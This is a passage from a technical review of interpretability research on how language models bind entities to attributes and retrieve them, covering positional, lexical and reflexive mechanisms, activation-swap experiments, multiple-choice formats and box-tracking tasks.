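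Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger report in the slides for their conference talk, *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, that accuracy on these tasks stays above 98% as the number of entities, n, grows. The experiments therefore show how models answer correctly, with only indirect evidence of why they sometimes fail.

### Three programs with the same output

Each proposed mechanism is a causal model with a single internal variable.

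| Mechanism | What the variable stores | How the program finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | P, the order index of the group that the question is about | Returns the answer from group P |
| Lexical | L, the word that the question names | Returns the answer from the group that contains L |
| Reflexive | R, the answer word | Looks for R in the context and returns it, or fails if R is not there |

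On an ordinary prompt, all three programs return the right answer, so accuracy cannot show which of them a network resembles.

The reflexive program seems pointless at first, since it needs the answer in order to look up the answer. It makes sense because of one-way attention. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" cannot carry "tea", so lexical retrieval cannot answer "Who loves tea?" But the activation at "tea" can carry a pointer to "Tim", which allows the following route:

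1. While the model processes the context, the activation at "tea" comes to hold a pointer to "Tim".
2. In the question, "tea" attends to the earlier "tea" and copies the pointer, which then moves to the last token.
3. The last token uses the pointer to attend to "Tim" in the context and copies the word.

An order index would work here too, because the activation at "Tim" can encode that Tim came fourth. One-way attention therefore makes the reflexive mechanism necessary only where the order index is unreliable. When the answer comes before the word mentioned in the question, the reflexive mechanism is the only one of the two alternatives to the order index that one-way attention allows.

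### The four-group swap

In the four-group example from the first section, the three programs give different answers after a swap. The original context is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and the question is about Tim. The counterfactual question is about Ann, who comes second in the counterfactual context and loves pie there. In the original run, overwriting P with 2 gives jam, overwriting L with Ann gives ale, and overwriting R with pie gives pie. If the swap has no effect, the answer is still tea.

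Write i_P, i_L and i_R for the groups that the three mechanisms select in the original context. Here they are 2, 1 and 3.

The researchers replaced the residual stream at the last token, which carries whatever mixture of the three signals the model uses. In Gemma-2-2B, the last token holds binding information at layers 16 to 18. One layer later, retrieval has already begun, so the same swap mostly makes the model output the counterfactual answer. For each model, the researchers therefore used the last layer at which the swap did not simply copy the finished answer.

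### Position is reliable near the ends of the list

With 20 groups, the order index controlled Gemma-2-2B's answer almost alone if i_P was at the start or end of the list. When i_P was in the middle, the model answered from group i_P in only about 20% of cases.

That figure understates the influence of position. Many of the other answers came from groups that none of the three mechanisms had selected, and these answers became rarer with distance from i_P. If i_P is 10, for example, an answer from group 9 or 11 counts as a failure of the positional mechanism, even though an imprecise order index probably produced that answer.

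Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern in all nine models, although position was more effective in larger Qwen models. When they repeated the swap in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for every n from 3 to 20, position became less effective in the middle as n increased. Li and colleagues, whose method sorts prompts by how well a hypothesis explains them, also found the U-shape in Gemma-2-2B. With ten groups, position worked well for the first three and the last.

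One likely reason is that the activations for middle groups are too similar. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict a group's place in the list from activations, both at the group's own tokens and at the last token. The classifier separated the first and last groups easily, but the middle groups overlapped, and they overlapped more in longer lists.

Zhou found a related pattern in lists of up to eight facts. His averaged templates, one for each place in the list, form a chain in which later neighbours are closer together. He treated each template as the address of a fact and worked out what the spacing implies if the network retrieves the fact with the nearest address. Let d be the distance from the intended address to its nearest neighbour, and suppose the activation includes normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. With T for the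 upper tail of the normal distribution,

1 − (n − 1)·T(d/2σ) ≤ probability of retrieving the intended fact ≤ 1 − T(d/2σ)

Retrieval can succeed at most 84% of the time if d is 2σ, and at most 69% if d is σ. Most failed retrievals would return a nearby fact, as they do in the swaps with 20 groups.

The addresses Zhou measured fit this account fairly well. Adding an averaged vector to the last token's activation redirected the model to the intended fact more often when that fact's address was farther from its neighbours. Distance explained 82% of the variation in success within models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate was 82% to 95% for the first fact. It fell towards the middle of the list and, in most lists, rose slightly at the end. The last fact has a neighbour on only one side, which may account for some of the rise. But the link between distance and success is a correlation in short lists,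 and the recovery at the end is much weaker than the one Gur-Arieh and colleagues found with 20 groups.

### The answer's place in its group

Where the positional mechanism fails, the model relies on the other two. It relies mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer comes first in its group, mainly on the lexical mechanism when the answer comes last, and on both when the answer is in the middle.

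One-way attention predicts this pattern. In "Mary performed pop music on the guitar", the activation at "guitar" can carry both "Mary" and "pop", so lexical retrieval can find it. The activation at "Mary" can carry neither of the later words, so the model must use a pointer to find it. "Pop" comes after one question word and before the other, so either mechanism can find it. This match between architecture and results is good evidence that the mechanisms are separate, rather than labels for whatever position doesn't explain.

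The mechanisms also affect one another. In one experiment, Gur-Arieh and colleagues held i_P at 6 and i_R at 14, moved i_L along the list, and averaged the logits for each group's answer. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms each produced a sharp peak at a single group, while the positional mechanism produced a broad hump. The lexical peak grew and the positional hump shrank when i_L was close to i_P, and the lexical peak shrank when i_L was close to i_R. When i_L and i_P were farther apart, the lexical and positional signals did not affect each other.

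These swaps make the mechanisms favour different answers, which ordinary prompts do not. In a further test, the researchers made the positional mechanism select the same group as the reflexive one (for answers that come first) or the lexical one (for answers that come last). The model then consistently gave that group's answer. This helps explain how accuracy can stay above 98% when the order index is so imprecise. The index can narrow the search to a few neighbouring groups, and a name or pointer can then pick out the right one.

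### A pointer or the finished answer

An answer of "pie" after the four-group swap could still come from either a pointer or the finished answer.

To distinguish a finished answer from a pointer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the counterfactual prompt so that its answer did not appear in the original context. In the example, Ann would love cod instead of pie. A finished answer would still produce "cod", but a pointer to "cod" would have no match in the original context. The model relied on position instead of answering "cod", and its answers scattered around i_P. The same happened when they replaced the name in the counterfactual question with one missing from the original context, such as Max, which left the lexical mechanism without a match.

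When the swap was repeated one layer later, where retrieval has begun, the model did answer with the word absent from the context. The network therefore did not block answers that are not in the context, so such a block cannot explain why the earlier swap failed to produce "cod".

In another test, the answer word stayed in the context, but the last token was blocked from attending to it. The model then no longer gave that word after a swap at the usual layer, but the block made no difference after a swap one layer later. Together, these tests are strong evidence that the activation holds a pointer to the answer at the usual layer and the answer itself at the next.

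### Tracing the signals by blocking attention

If the reflexive pointer must travel from the context to the question and then to the last token, cutting either link should prevent the model from answering. Lexical retrieval should need only the second link, because the word in the question is the search term. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2-2B. In the table, "queried word" means the word as it appears in the question.

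| Attention blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| From the last token to the queried word | 37% |
| From the last token to the queried word and the token after it | 8% |
| From the last token to the token after the queried word only | 97% |
| From the last token and the token after the queried word, both to the queried word | 6% |
| From the queried word to its earlier mention and the next token, when the answer comes first in its group | 6% |
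| From the queried word to the correct answer, when the answer comes second | 86% |
| From the queried word to all members of all groups, when the answer comes second | 90% |

The first five rows show that the last token gets its information from the queried word. A copy also passes through the next token, so blocking only the direct route leaves 37%. Blocking the direct route was effective at layers 11 to 16.

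The sixth row supports the account of the reflexive mechanism, in which the queried word gets the pointer from its earlier mention. This happens at layers 8 to 12, and blocking the word's attention to the other members of the same group had no effect. Swaps at the context tokens suggest a similar order. These tokens hold the reflexive signal that the model uses at layers 6 to 12, and the positional and lexical signals that it uses at layers 12 to 19. The pointer probably has to be ready earlier because it involves an extra step.

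Accuracy barely drops in the last two rows, as expected if lexical retrieval can start from the question alone. In the previous section's account of the positional mechanism, the queried word copies an order index from its earlier mention. Blocking the queried word's attention to every entity in the context should prevent this, yet accuracy is still 90%. Either lexical retrieval alone can produce most of the correct answers when the answer comes second, or the order index reaches the last token by another route, perhaps through tokens next to the entities.

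### One formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms into a single causal model that predicts a logit for the answer in each group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

The first term is the positional mechanism. N is a normal curve centred on group i_P, so neighbouring groups get some of the boost too. Its width depends on the place in the list:

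σ(i_P) = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

The area under a normal curve is fixed, so a wider curve has a lower peak. A single weight, w_pos, can therefore describe a signal that is strong and precise at the ends of the list but weak and blurred in the middle.

The second and third terms represent the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. The expression 1{i = i_L} equals 1 for group i_L and 0 for every other group, so each term raises the logit of only one answer. Each term has a separate weight for every place in the list. With 20 groups, the formula has 44 adjustable numbers: 20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights, w_pos, α, β and γ.

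Suppose, with invented weights, that w_pos = 5, w_lex = 2 and w_ref = 1 in the four-group example. Changing only the width of the positional curve changes the most likely answer:

| Answer | Selected by | Probability with σ = 0.4 | Probability with σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ale | lexical | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| jam | positional | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| pie | reflexive | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| tea | none | 0.01 | 0.03 |

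Position determines the answer when the curve is narrow. When it is wide, "ale" and "pie" score higher because they are next to "jam", and the lexical boost puts "ale" ahead. For answers in second place, the researchers fitted a curve that was narrow at the start of the list, wide in the middle and narrower again towards the end.

This approach builds on *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), which merges several partly accurate causal models into one that uses different variables for different inputs. That paper notes that a hypothesis with less internal structure is easier to make accurate but is also a weaker claim. The mixture keeps all three variables for every input, so it is a substantial claim. But its 40 position-specific weights only describe how strong the lexical and reflexive mechanisms are at each position, without explaining why.

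### How well the formula fits

To fit the formula, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 swaps for each combination of i_P, i_L and i_R. With 20 groups, there were 8,000 combinations and 1.2 million swaps. They converted the logits of the 20 candidate answers into probabilities for each swap, then averaged the probabilities over the 150 swaps in each combination. They fitted the formula to 70% of the resulting distributions and kept the rest for validation and testing.

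They scored predictions by Jensen–Shannon similarity. To compare distributions p and q, let m be their average and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, in bits:

similarity = 1 − ½KL(p‖m) − ½KL(q‖m)

The score is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B on the music task:

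| Version of the formula | Answer first in group | Answer second | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with measured positional curves | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| All three, with position limited to one group | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
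| Position alone, as a normal curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position alone, limited to one group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Lexical term alone | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Reflexive term alone | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Same probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95, compared with 0.44 for position alone and 0.50 for a uniform guess. It scores close to the version with measured positional curves, so a normal curve describes the blurring well. As expected from the swaps, removing the lexical term makes almost no difference when the answer comes first, and removing the reflexive term makes little difference when the answer comes last.

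The comparison between 0.95 and 0.44 understates how useful position is. The version that scores 0.44 puts all its probability on group i_P, and the similarity score penalizes such certainty heavily. If the network gives that group a probability of 0.2 on average, this version scores 0.39, however the rest is split among the other groups. A version that also uses only position, but spreads its probability in a normal curve, averages about 0.76. So the data are strong evidence against an exact order index as the only mechanism, but a blurred order index accounts for much of the behaviour.

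The formula also fits well on the sports task and in Qwen2.5-7B, with scores from 0.92 to 0.95. When the answer comes first, removing the reflexive term lowers the score less in Qwen than in Gemma (to 0.86 against 0.69 on the music task), so the balance between mechanisms differs between models even when the same formula fits both.

### What averaging hides

The paper's abstract describes the result as 95% agreement with the model's next-token distributions. This means that the formula comes close to the average of 150 distributions from prompts with different words, not that it predicts the answer to 95% of prompts.

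Very different behaviour can produce the same average. For example, when i_P is 10, the averaged distribution might give a probability of 0.5 to group 10 and 0.25 each to groups 9 and 11. Every prompt might produce this distribution, in which case the order index is always blurred. Or half the prompts might give all the probability to group 10, a quarter to group 9 and a quarter to group 11. The index would then be precise in each prompt but sometimes wrong, and something about the words in the prompt might determine when. A formula that matched the average would score 1.00 in both cases, but in the second, its most probable group would match the model's choice for only half the prompts.

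The lexical and reflexive weights are ambiguous in the same way. A moderate lexical weight could mean that the lexical mechanism has a moderate effect in every prompt, or that it determines the answer in some prompts and has no effect in the rest. The formula has no input for the words themselves, so it cannot predict which prompts would show a decisive effect and which would show none.

It also has no term for interactions. The lexical weight depends only on i_L, so it cannot shrink when i_R is nearby, even though the lexical peak in the averaged logits shrinks. The high score suggests that interactions have little effect on average over all combinations, but their effect could still be large when two indices are close.

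### Number of groups, length and wording

The positional mechanism weakens as the number of groups grows, and at the lengths tested, the number of groups matters much more than the number of tokens. Prompts with more groups are also longer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated the two effects by adding filler to prompts with 3 to 19 groups until they were as long as prompts with 20. The results stayed close to those for unpadded prompts with the same number of groups, rather than matching those for 20 groups.

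They also varied the wording, since identical clauses might lead a model to count them. For both the boxes task and the music task, they wrote 12 ways to phrase a group and chose one at random for each group. In a box prompt, for example, one object might be described as "is stored in" its box and another as "ended up in" a different one. The mixture of mechanisms did not change, so it does not depend on exact repetition. However, each prompt was still a simple list of clauses, each stating one complete group.

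### Filler and "lost in the middle"

To make the prompts more like ordinary text, the researchers wrote 1,000 filler sentences that introduce nothing to bind, such as "this is a known fact", and inserted up to 500 tokens of them between neighbouring groups. The longest prompts had about 10,000 tokens of filler.

In Gemma-2-2B on the boxes task, adding filler until the prompt was ten times longer barely changed the balance of mechanisms. With still more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened. More answers came from group i_P or from groups that no mechanism had selected, and answers of the second kind spread more widely around i_P. At 10,000 tokens, the order index had almost no effect in the first half of the list, except in the first group, but still had some in the second half. So once a prompt is long enough, its length matters as well as the number of groups.

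Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the weaker lexical mechanism and noisier order index might together explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models use information from the middle of a long prompt less well than information near either end. A typical test of this effect, also used in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), gives the model 20 documents and puts the one with the answer first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last.

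The suggested link to "lost in the middle" is plausible, but the swaps do not test it directly. They show what the model does when the mechanisms point to different answers, whereas "lost in the middle" refers to mistakes on unaltered prompts, where the mechanisms point to the same answer. The two patterns also differ somewhat. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the order index is weakest through most of the first half of the list rather than around its centre.

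There are also rival explanations for the U-shape. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives it for untrained transformers. Early tokens have more influence because every later token can attend to them in each layer. The final token has a direct route to the output through its own residual stream. Tokens in between have very little influence, and they have less in deeper networks. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) instead attributes the U-shape to the kind of retrieval that training requires. In its experiments, training on tasks that required long-term retrieval made models favour the start of a text, training on tasks that mostly required recent information made them favour the end, and training on both produced the U-shape.

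The padding control suggests that architecture alone does not explain the weak order index. If only a token's place in the prompt mattered, the middle one of three groups in a padded prompt should be as hard to retrieve by position as the middle groups of 20. But Chowdhury presents the U-shape in untrained models only as a baseline that training may change. The explanation based on training demands is compatible with the three mechanisms, because it concerns why a network would learn to favour the ends, not how it retrieves an answer.

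*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) comes closer to testing ordinary mistakes, which models make without any swapped activations. Open models read a list assigning a task to each entity, then 256 tokens of unrelated text, then a question about one entity. In seven models, the queried entity's position in the list predicted failure with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.84. (AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random failure above a random success, so 0.5 is guessing.) Adding a measure of how much the entities' activations overlapped raised the AUROC by less than 0.005.

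However, the order index did not predict which wrong answer the models gave. Wrong answers came from neighbouring places in the list no more often than chance, whereas wrong answers after a swap cluster around i_P. Recall was also best for early entities and did not recover at the end of the list, possibly because of the text before the question. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the two settings are not directly comparable and that they tested only the positional part of the account. The full formula could still predict the wrong answers if the lexical or reflexive mechanism causes them.

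## Prompt formats that the identifier account does not fit

Varied wording and moderate amounts of filler made little difference to how models retrieve an answer from a list. But in those lists, every entity group had its own clause and most items were a single word. Multiple-choice options, long descriptions and sentences in which two people share an object do not follow this pattern, and each causes a different problem for the idea that an entity and its attribute share an abstract tag.

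### Multiple choice with the options first

In an appendix, Feng and Steinhardt report a counterexample to their hypothesis. The model has to classify a film review as positive or negative and answer with a letter. The options come before the review, so the model has to link each letter to its option before it has information about which one it will need. LLaMA-30b could not do the task in this order, so the researchers used Tulu-13b, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions.

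| | Original prompt | Counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First option | C: Negative | A: Negative |
| Second option | A: Positive | C: Positive |
| Right answer for a positive review | A | C |

"Negative" is the first option in both prompts and "Positive" is the second. If shared tags link the options to the letters, then in both runs the activation at "Negative" holds that word and tag 0, and the activation at "Positive" holds that word and tag 1. Copying these activations from the counterfactual run into the original should therefore change nothing. The letters' activations differ between the runs, but the swap does not include them, so the model should still answer A to a positive review.

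The researchers copied the activations at the end of each line, starting from the last token and gradually extending the copied part towards the letter. They counted how often the model then gave the correct answer for the counterfactual prompt. Copying the activations of just the last two tokens reversed almost all the answers. In the first line, these tokens are "ative" and the whitespace after it, which are identical in both prompts. The prompts differ only in their letters, so attention must have carried information about the letters to the ends of the lines. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding, meaning that one activation holds both the option and its letter.

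Direct binding is possible here because the letter comes before the option, so the option's tokens can attend to it. But in CAPITALS a person's name also comes before the country, and swaps found no sign that the country's activation contained the name. Having the answer first in its group is not enough either, because the SHAPES prompts also have this order, and exchanging tags worked there. It is still unclear why this format leads to direct binding and the other two do not.

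The swap also doesn't show whether the end of the line contains the letter itself or a pointer to it, because both letters appear in both prompts. A counterfactual prompt with the letters D and E would distinguish these possibilities, because a pointer to D would have no matching letter in the original prompt.

A tag that depends on the letter's place in the alphabet could also explain the result. "Negative" would then have one tag when its letter is A and another when it is C, and copying the tag would reverse the answer. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) found that shuffling the letters of multiple-choice options substantially rearranged the activations at those letters in another model, Qwen3-8B. This is some evidence that the model mixes place in the list with place in the alphabet. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the activations mostly followed the order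 of the list. But a tag that depends on the letter would also contradict the original hypothesis, in which tags are independent of the words they mark.

### Multiple choice with the question first

Exams and benchmarks usually put the question before the options, so a model can judge each option as it reads. The order index reappears in this format. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of interpreting networks, tests a causal model that finds the correct option's position in the list and then looks up the letter there. Suppose the correct option is first in the original prompt and third in the counterfactual prompt, and the two prompts use different letters. The language model should give the letter of the original prompt's third option if the swapped subspace holds the order index, or the letter of the counterfactual prompt's correct option if it holds the finished answer.

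On a benchmark of school science questions, subspaces found by distributed alignment search matched the prediction for the order index with an IIA of 0.88 in Gemma 2 and 0.84 in Llama 3.1, at each model's best layer. This is good evidence for an order index, although the benchmark includes only questions that the models answer correctly.

The model still has to get from the third option to its letter, and one of Wong and colleagues' experiments suggests that direct binding plays a role in this step. They used pairs of prompts that had the same options in the same places but with two of the letters swapped. They then copied the activation at the newline after each of those two options to the newline after the same option in the other prompt. An activation that held only the option and its place in the list would be the same in both prompts, so copying it should do nothing. They scored the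 effect on the logit of the source prompt's answer, where 0 means the logit did not change and 1 means it reached its value in the source run. The score was 1.02 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.76 in Qwen3-8B. The activation at the newline therefore carries the letter as well, much as the one at the end of the line does in Tulu-13b.

Information about an option seems to collect at the newline in other models too. *Listening to the Wise Few* (Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov et al., 2024) studied 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found middle-layer attention heads whose queries at the last token match the key at the newline after the correct option. Switching such heads off reduced accuracy nearly to chance.

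An order index and direct binding could therefore work together. The model would use the index to select a line, then get the letter from the activation at the end of that line. In the lookback account's terms, the index is the address and the letter is part of the payload.

Some models may also have default letters for multiple-choice options, which need no binding. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested models on questions with options labelled Q, Z, R and X. Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B sometimes favoured A, B, C or D at first and switched to the prompt's letters only in late layers. This would happen if the models first converted an option's position into the usual letter for that position.

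### Attributes that are a sentence long

In Feng and Steinhardt's BIOS task, the model has to infer a person's occupation from a short biography. If the name and the biography share a tag, swapping either should have the same effects as in CAPITALS. Swapping the names had those effects, but swapping the biographies did not.

The failure comes from the swap, which replaced the activation at only the first token of the biography. That activation cannot contain an occupation that later words imply, so copying it would leave the answer unchanged whether the model used tags, direct binding or anything else. Feng and Steinhardt did not expect the swap to work. ID vectors from BIOS probably transferred poorly to CAPITALS for the same reason, since half of them came from the first words of biographies.

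But long attributes also show that the hypothesis is incomplete. When the attribute is "France", it is clear which activation should have the tag. For a biography of 30 tokens, the hypothesis does not specify whether the tag is on every token, on the last one or on the words that reveal the job. Replacing the activations for the whole biography would avoid the question, but it would also move any direct link to the person's name, so success would not be evidence for tags in particular. Replacing only those for the final tokens would be more informative, given how much information the ends of lines carry in multiple-choice prompts.

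### Two people's traits at one token

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) also used long descriptions, and they did look at the ends of sentences. They asked whether the activation at one token can hold information about two people. In the tag account, an attribute's activation holds one word and one tag, so a token in Bob's description should hold information only about Bob.

The researchers used 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters with four sentences per character. Every character has one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery, which the description implies but does not name. The researchers took the activation at the period ending each sentence, from layer 45 of 64 in Qwen3-32B, and trained a probe to predict the trait of every character described up to that point.

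An ordinary linear probe has one direction per trait. That cannot work for two characters at the same token, since it would give the same answer for both. The multi-slot probe instead has several complete sets of directions, called slots, and learns which to use for which character:

1. Each slot k has a matrix Wₖ that turns the activation h into a score for each of the 15 traits.
2. Each character e has a matrix Rₑ that turns the same activation into weights over the slots, αₑ = softmax(Rₑᵀh).
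3. The prediction for character e is the weighted mixture, softmax(Σₖ αₑₖ Wₖᵀh).

The training does not assign roles to the slots. With four slots, one came to specialize in the character whose description contains the token, and another in the character described just before. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the current-entity and prior-entity slots.

The probe's overall accuracy was 29.7% with one slot, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four. Of the 144 predictions per prompt, 32 are about the current character and 28 about the previous one. A probe that always got the current character right and guessed the rest would score about 27%, and one that also got the previous character right would score about 46%. The one-slot and two-slot accuracies are close to these scores, so two slots capture most of what can be decoded from the activations about the two nearest characters. Earlier characters are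 harder to decode, except for the first one in the list.

The current-entity and prior-entity slots use nearly orthogonal directions for the same trait, such as "this character is patient" and "the previous character was patient" (the correlation between the slots' weights is 0.11). Traits with similar directions in one slot are only somewhat likely to have similar directions in the other (the correlation is 0.34), so the prior-entity slot is not just a rotated copy of the current-entity slot. Adding a second slot raised accuracy by a similar amount in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and in the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

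### Which questions use the previous person's trait

To test whether the model uses the prior-entity slot, Bogdan and Lindsey switched to short lists, such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave." Information about Alice may be at Alice's own tokens (current-entity) or at Bob's (prior-entity). They ran four tests of 200 trials each, changing the activations in one place or the other.

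| Question | Change at the person's own tokens | Change at the next person's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Large effect | Answer shifts as predicted |
| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | No clear effect | "Yes" becomes more likely |
| Is anyone in the list tall? | "Yes" becomes more likely | Almost no effect |
| What is the tall person's name? | Answer shifts as predicted | Almost no effect |

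For the first question, Alice and Carol trade places in the counterfactual prompt, so that David comes after Alice. The researchers copied the activations for the sentences about Bob and David, which are worded the same in both prompts. The answer shifted from Bob towards David, and the shift was larger when they replaced keys than when they replaced values. This suggests that an attention head finds the answer by searching for a token that encodes "the previous person is Alice".

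In the second test, the researchers averaged the activations that follow a person with a given trait, and used the averages to change what Bob's token encodes about Alice from "tall" to "uncool". They didn't copy an activation from a list in which neighbours conflict because that could also copy the model's conclusion that they conflict. The model became more likely to report a conflict when they made this change at the input to the MLPs, and less likely when they made the reverse change. Changing the keys and values had no such effect. The comparison therefore seems to happen at Bob's token, inside the MLPs.

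The last two questions ask for a fact about one person, and information about the prior entity made almost no difference to the answers. In the third test, the original list calls Alice funny and the counterfactual list calls her tall. Copying the activations at Bob's tokens from the counterfactual list brings in some information that the person before him is tall, but the model still did not report a tall person.

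These null results are strong because the swap replaced the whole activation at Bob's tokens, not only the directions that the probe had found. The third test is more convincing than the fourth because a single sign of a tall person anywhere should be enough for a "yes". In the fourth test, Alice's own tokens could have outweighed a real contribution from Bob's. The positive result for "Who came after Alice?" is less specific, since a whole activation carries more than one slot. That test also depends on the previous person's name, while the probe covered only traits.

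Feng and Steinhardt claim that only the word and the tag affect the answer. This holds for questions about a single person, such as "Is anyone tall?", where information about Alice's trait at Bob's tokens has no effect. The claim fails for questions that compare neighbours.

### Two bindings that share a word

A sentence can also require two bindings for one word. Bogdan and Lindsey's example is "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model must then complete a statement such as "Alice is the one who prepares".

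If the activation at "food" only collected the words that relate to it, it would contain {Alice, prepares, Bob, consumes}. The activation at "drinks" would contain the same four words, so the two activations could not be distinguished by them. Fodor and Pylyshyn described the same problem with John, Bill, Mary and Sally. A tag for each clause could solve it in principle, if "food" had the tags of both its clauses. But Feng and Steinhardt's hypothesis gives each attribute one tag, so it does not cover this case.

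The researchers tested many models on 400 such prompts, counting only trials in which the model named one of the two objects. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. A score of 75% is not evidence of success, because a model that stored only one of the two bindings at each object could reach it by answering half the questions correctly and guessing on the rest.

Qwen3-32B, the smallest model in the test, scored barely above chance. Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct often gave wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.5 also did poorly. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. They did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, respectively, which are earlier or smaller models from the same families.

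In one control, which gave the facts in four separate sentences ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."), most models were almost perfect, so the number of facts was not the problem. Models also did much better on a second control, "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each name comes after the object and can store its own link to that object. Bogdan and Lindsey conclude that models struggle to store and retrieve two bindings at one token.

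That is plausible, but the controls also replace an unusual construction with common ones. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", the first verb's object doesn't appear until the end of the second clause. A model that had rarely encountered such sentences in training might attach "food" only to Bob, regardless of its capacity for storing bindings. Testing an equally rare construction that gives each verb its own object would help distinguish the two explanations.

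How the successful models do this is unknown. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three possibilities: a single vector for each pair, such as "Alice prepares"; two slots at the object, each holding a person and a verb; or one binding at "food" and the other at the period after it. Only the first two put both bindings on one token. The test measures only the next word. A model that can write out its reasoning could split the sentence in two before answering, which would turn the hard version into the easy one.

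### Information that is present and information that is used

The order-index probes in Qwen3-14B decoded information that the network does not use. Alice's trait at Bob's tokens is a more complicated case, because the model uses it to detect a conflict between neighbours but not to answer whether anyone is tall. Whether a model uses a piece of information can therefore depend on the question in the prompt.

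Whether decodable information affects the answer can also depend on the token. In multiple-choice prompts that put the question first, Wong and colleagues could decode the winning option's place in the list at the newline after the last option. Replacing the activation's component along the probe's directions had almost no effect there, but it had a strong effect at the last token before the answer. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch when objects leave a box. Probes can decode a tag at the box's token, but only interventions at the objects' tokens change the answer.

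Such null results apply only to the directions that the experimenter replaced. Wong and colleagues caution that a probe's directions may miss part of what the network uses. When they swapped whole newline activations at individual options, the answer did change.

A network can also use information that does not determine its answer. Tulchinskii and colleagues found heads that are necessary for multiple choice. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, picking the option that a single head scored highest was up to 27.4 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answer. Later layers apparently override some correct selections. Part of the gap may come from the method, though. The researchers used labelled examples to choose the best head, and they removed the rotary position encoding from its scores, so those scores differ from the attention scores that the model computes.

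A probe's failure to find a value at a token does not show that the token plays no part in binding. When a name comes before its country, the activation at the name cannot contain the country, but Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that the model may still use the name token as an address.

They also show why wrong answers alone cannot reveal whether information is missing or merely unused. Suppose a model retains a binding with probability s, finds it with probability a if it is there, and otherwise guesses correctly with probability b. Its accuracy is

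p = b + (1 − b)·s·a

Accuracy depends on s and a only through their product. With b = 0.5, an accuracy of 0.6 could mean that the model stores a fifth of the bindings and retrieves all of those, or that it stores all of them and retrieves a fifth. Similarly, when Qwen3-32B makes errors on "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", it might have stored both bindings at "food" in a form that it can't retrieve when answering the question, as happens with Alice's trait at Bob's tokens, or it might never have stored one of them.

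## How models handle changes to a binding

In all the prompts so far, a binding stays fixed once the text has stated it. But a program can reassign a variable, and a text can describe a change. In an example from Oh and Demberg, Boxes R, S and T contain a rabbit, a sock and a toy. The next sentence is "Swap the items of Box S and Box R", so when the model is asked what Box R contains, the correct answer is the sock instead of the rabbit.

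Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the swap sentence cannot change the activations at the earlier tokens "rabbit" and "sock". The model can write new bindings at later tokens, or keep the old ones and work out the effect of the swap when it reaches a question.

### The box task and later tests

*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) introduced the task that much of this research adapts. A text lists the contents of seven boxes, followed by up to 12 operations that put objects into a box, remove them or move them to another box. The model must give the final contents of each box. Kim and Schuster scored answers separately according to how many operations had affected the box, because a model can get an untouched box right by copying the initial list. They had reanalysed an earlier study in which probes appeared to recover about 75% of entity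 states from a network's activations, and found that the probes were 3.1% accurate in the cases that required tracking a change.

GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the boxes' initial contents. Only the GPT-3.5 models, which OpenAI had trained on code as well as text, tracked changes. The one that Kim and Schuster studied most closely was right in just over 25% of cases after seven operations on the same box. In Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal's *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), the best open model reached 64.9% accuracy on boxes affected by at least one operation.

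Retrieving a fixed binding and applying a change to it seem to be separate abilities. In the 2024 study, Llama-7B was right about 98% of the time for untouched boxes and 4% for changed ones. FLoat-7B, the arithmetic-trained version that did better on static lists, was right only 6% of the time for changed boxes.

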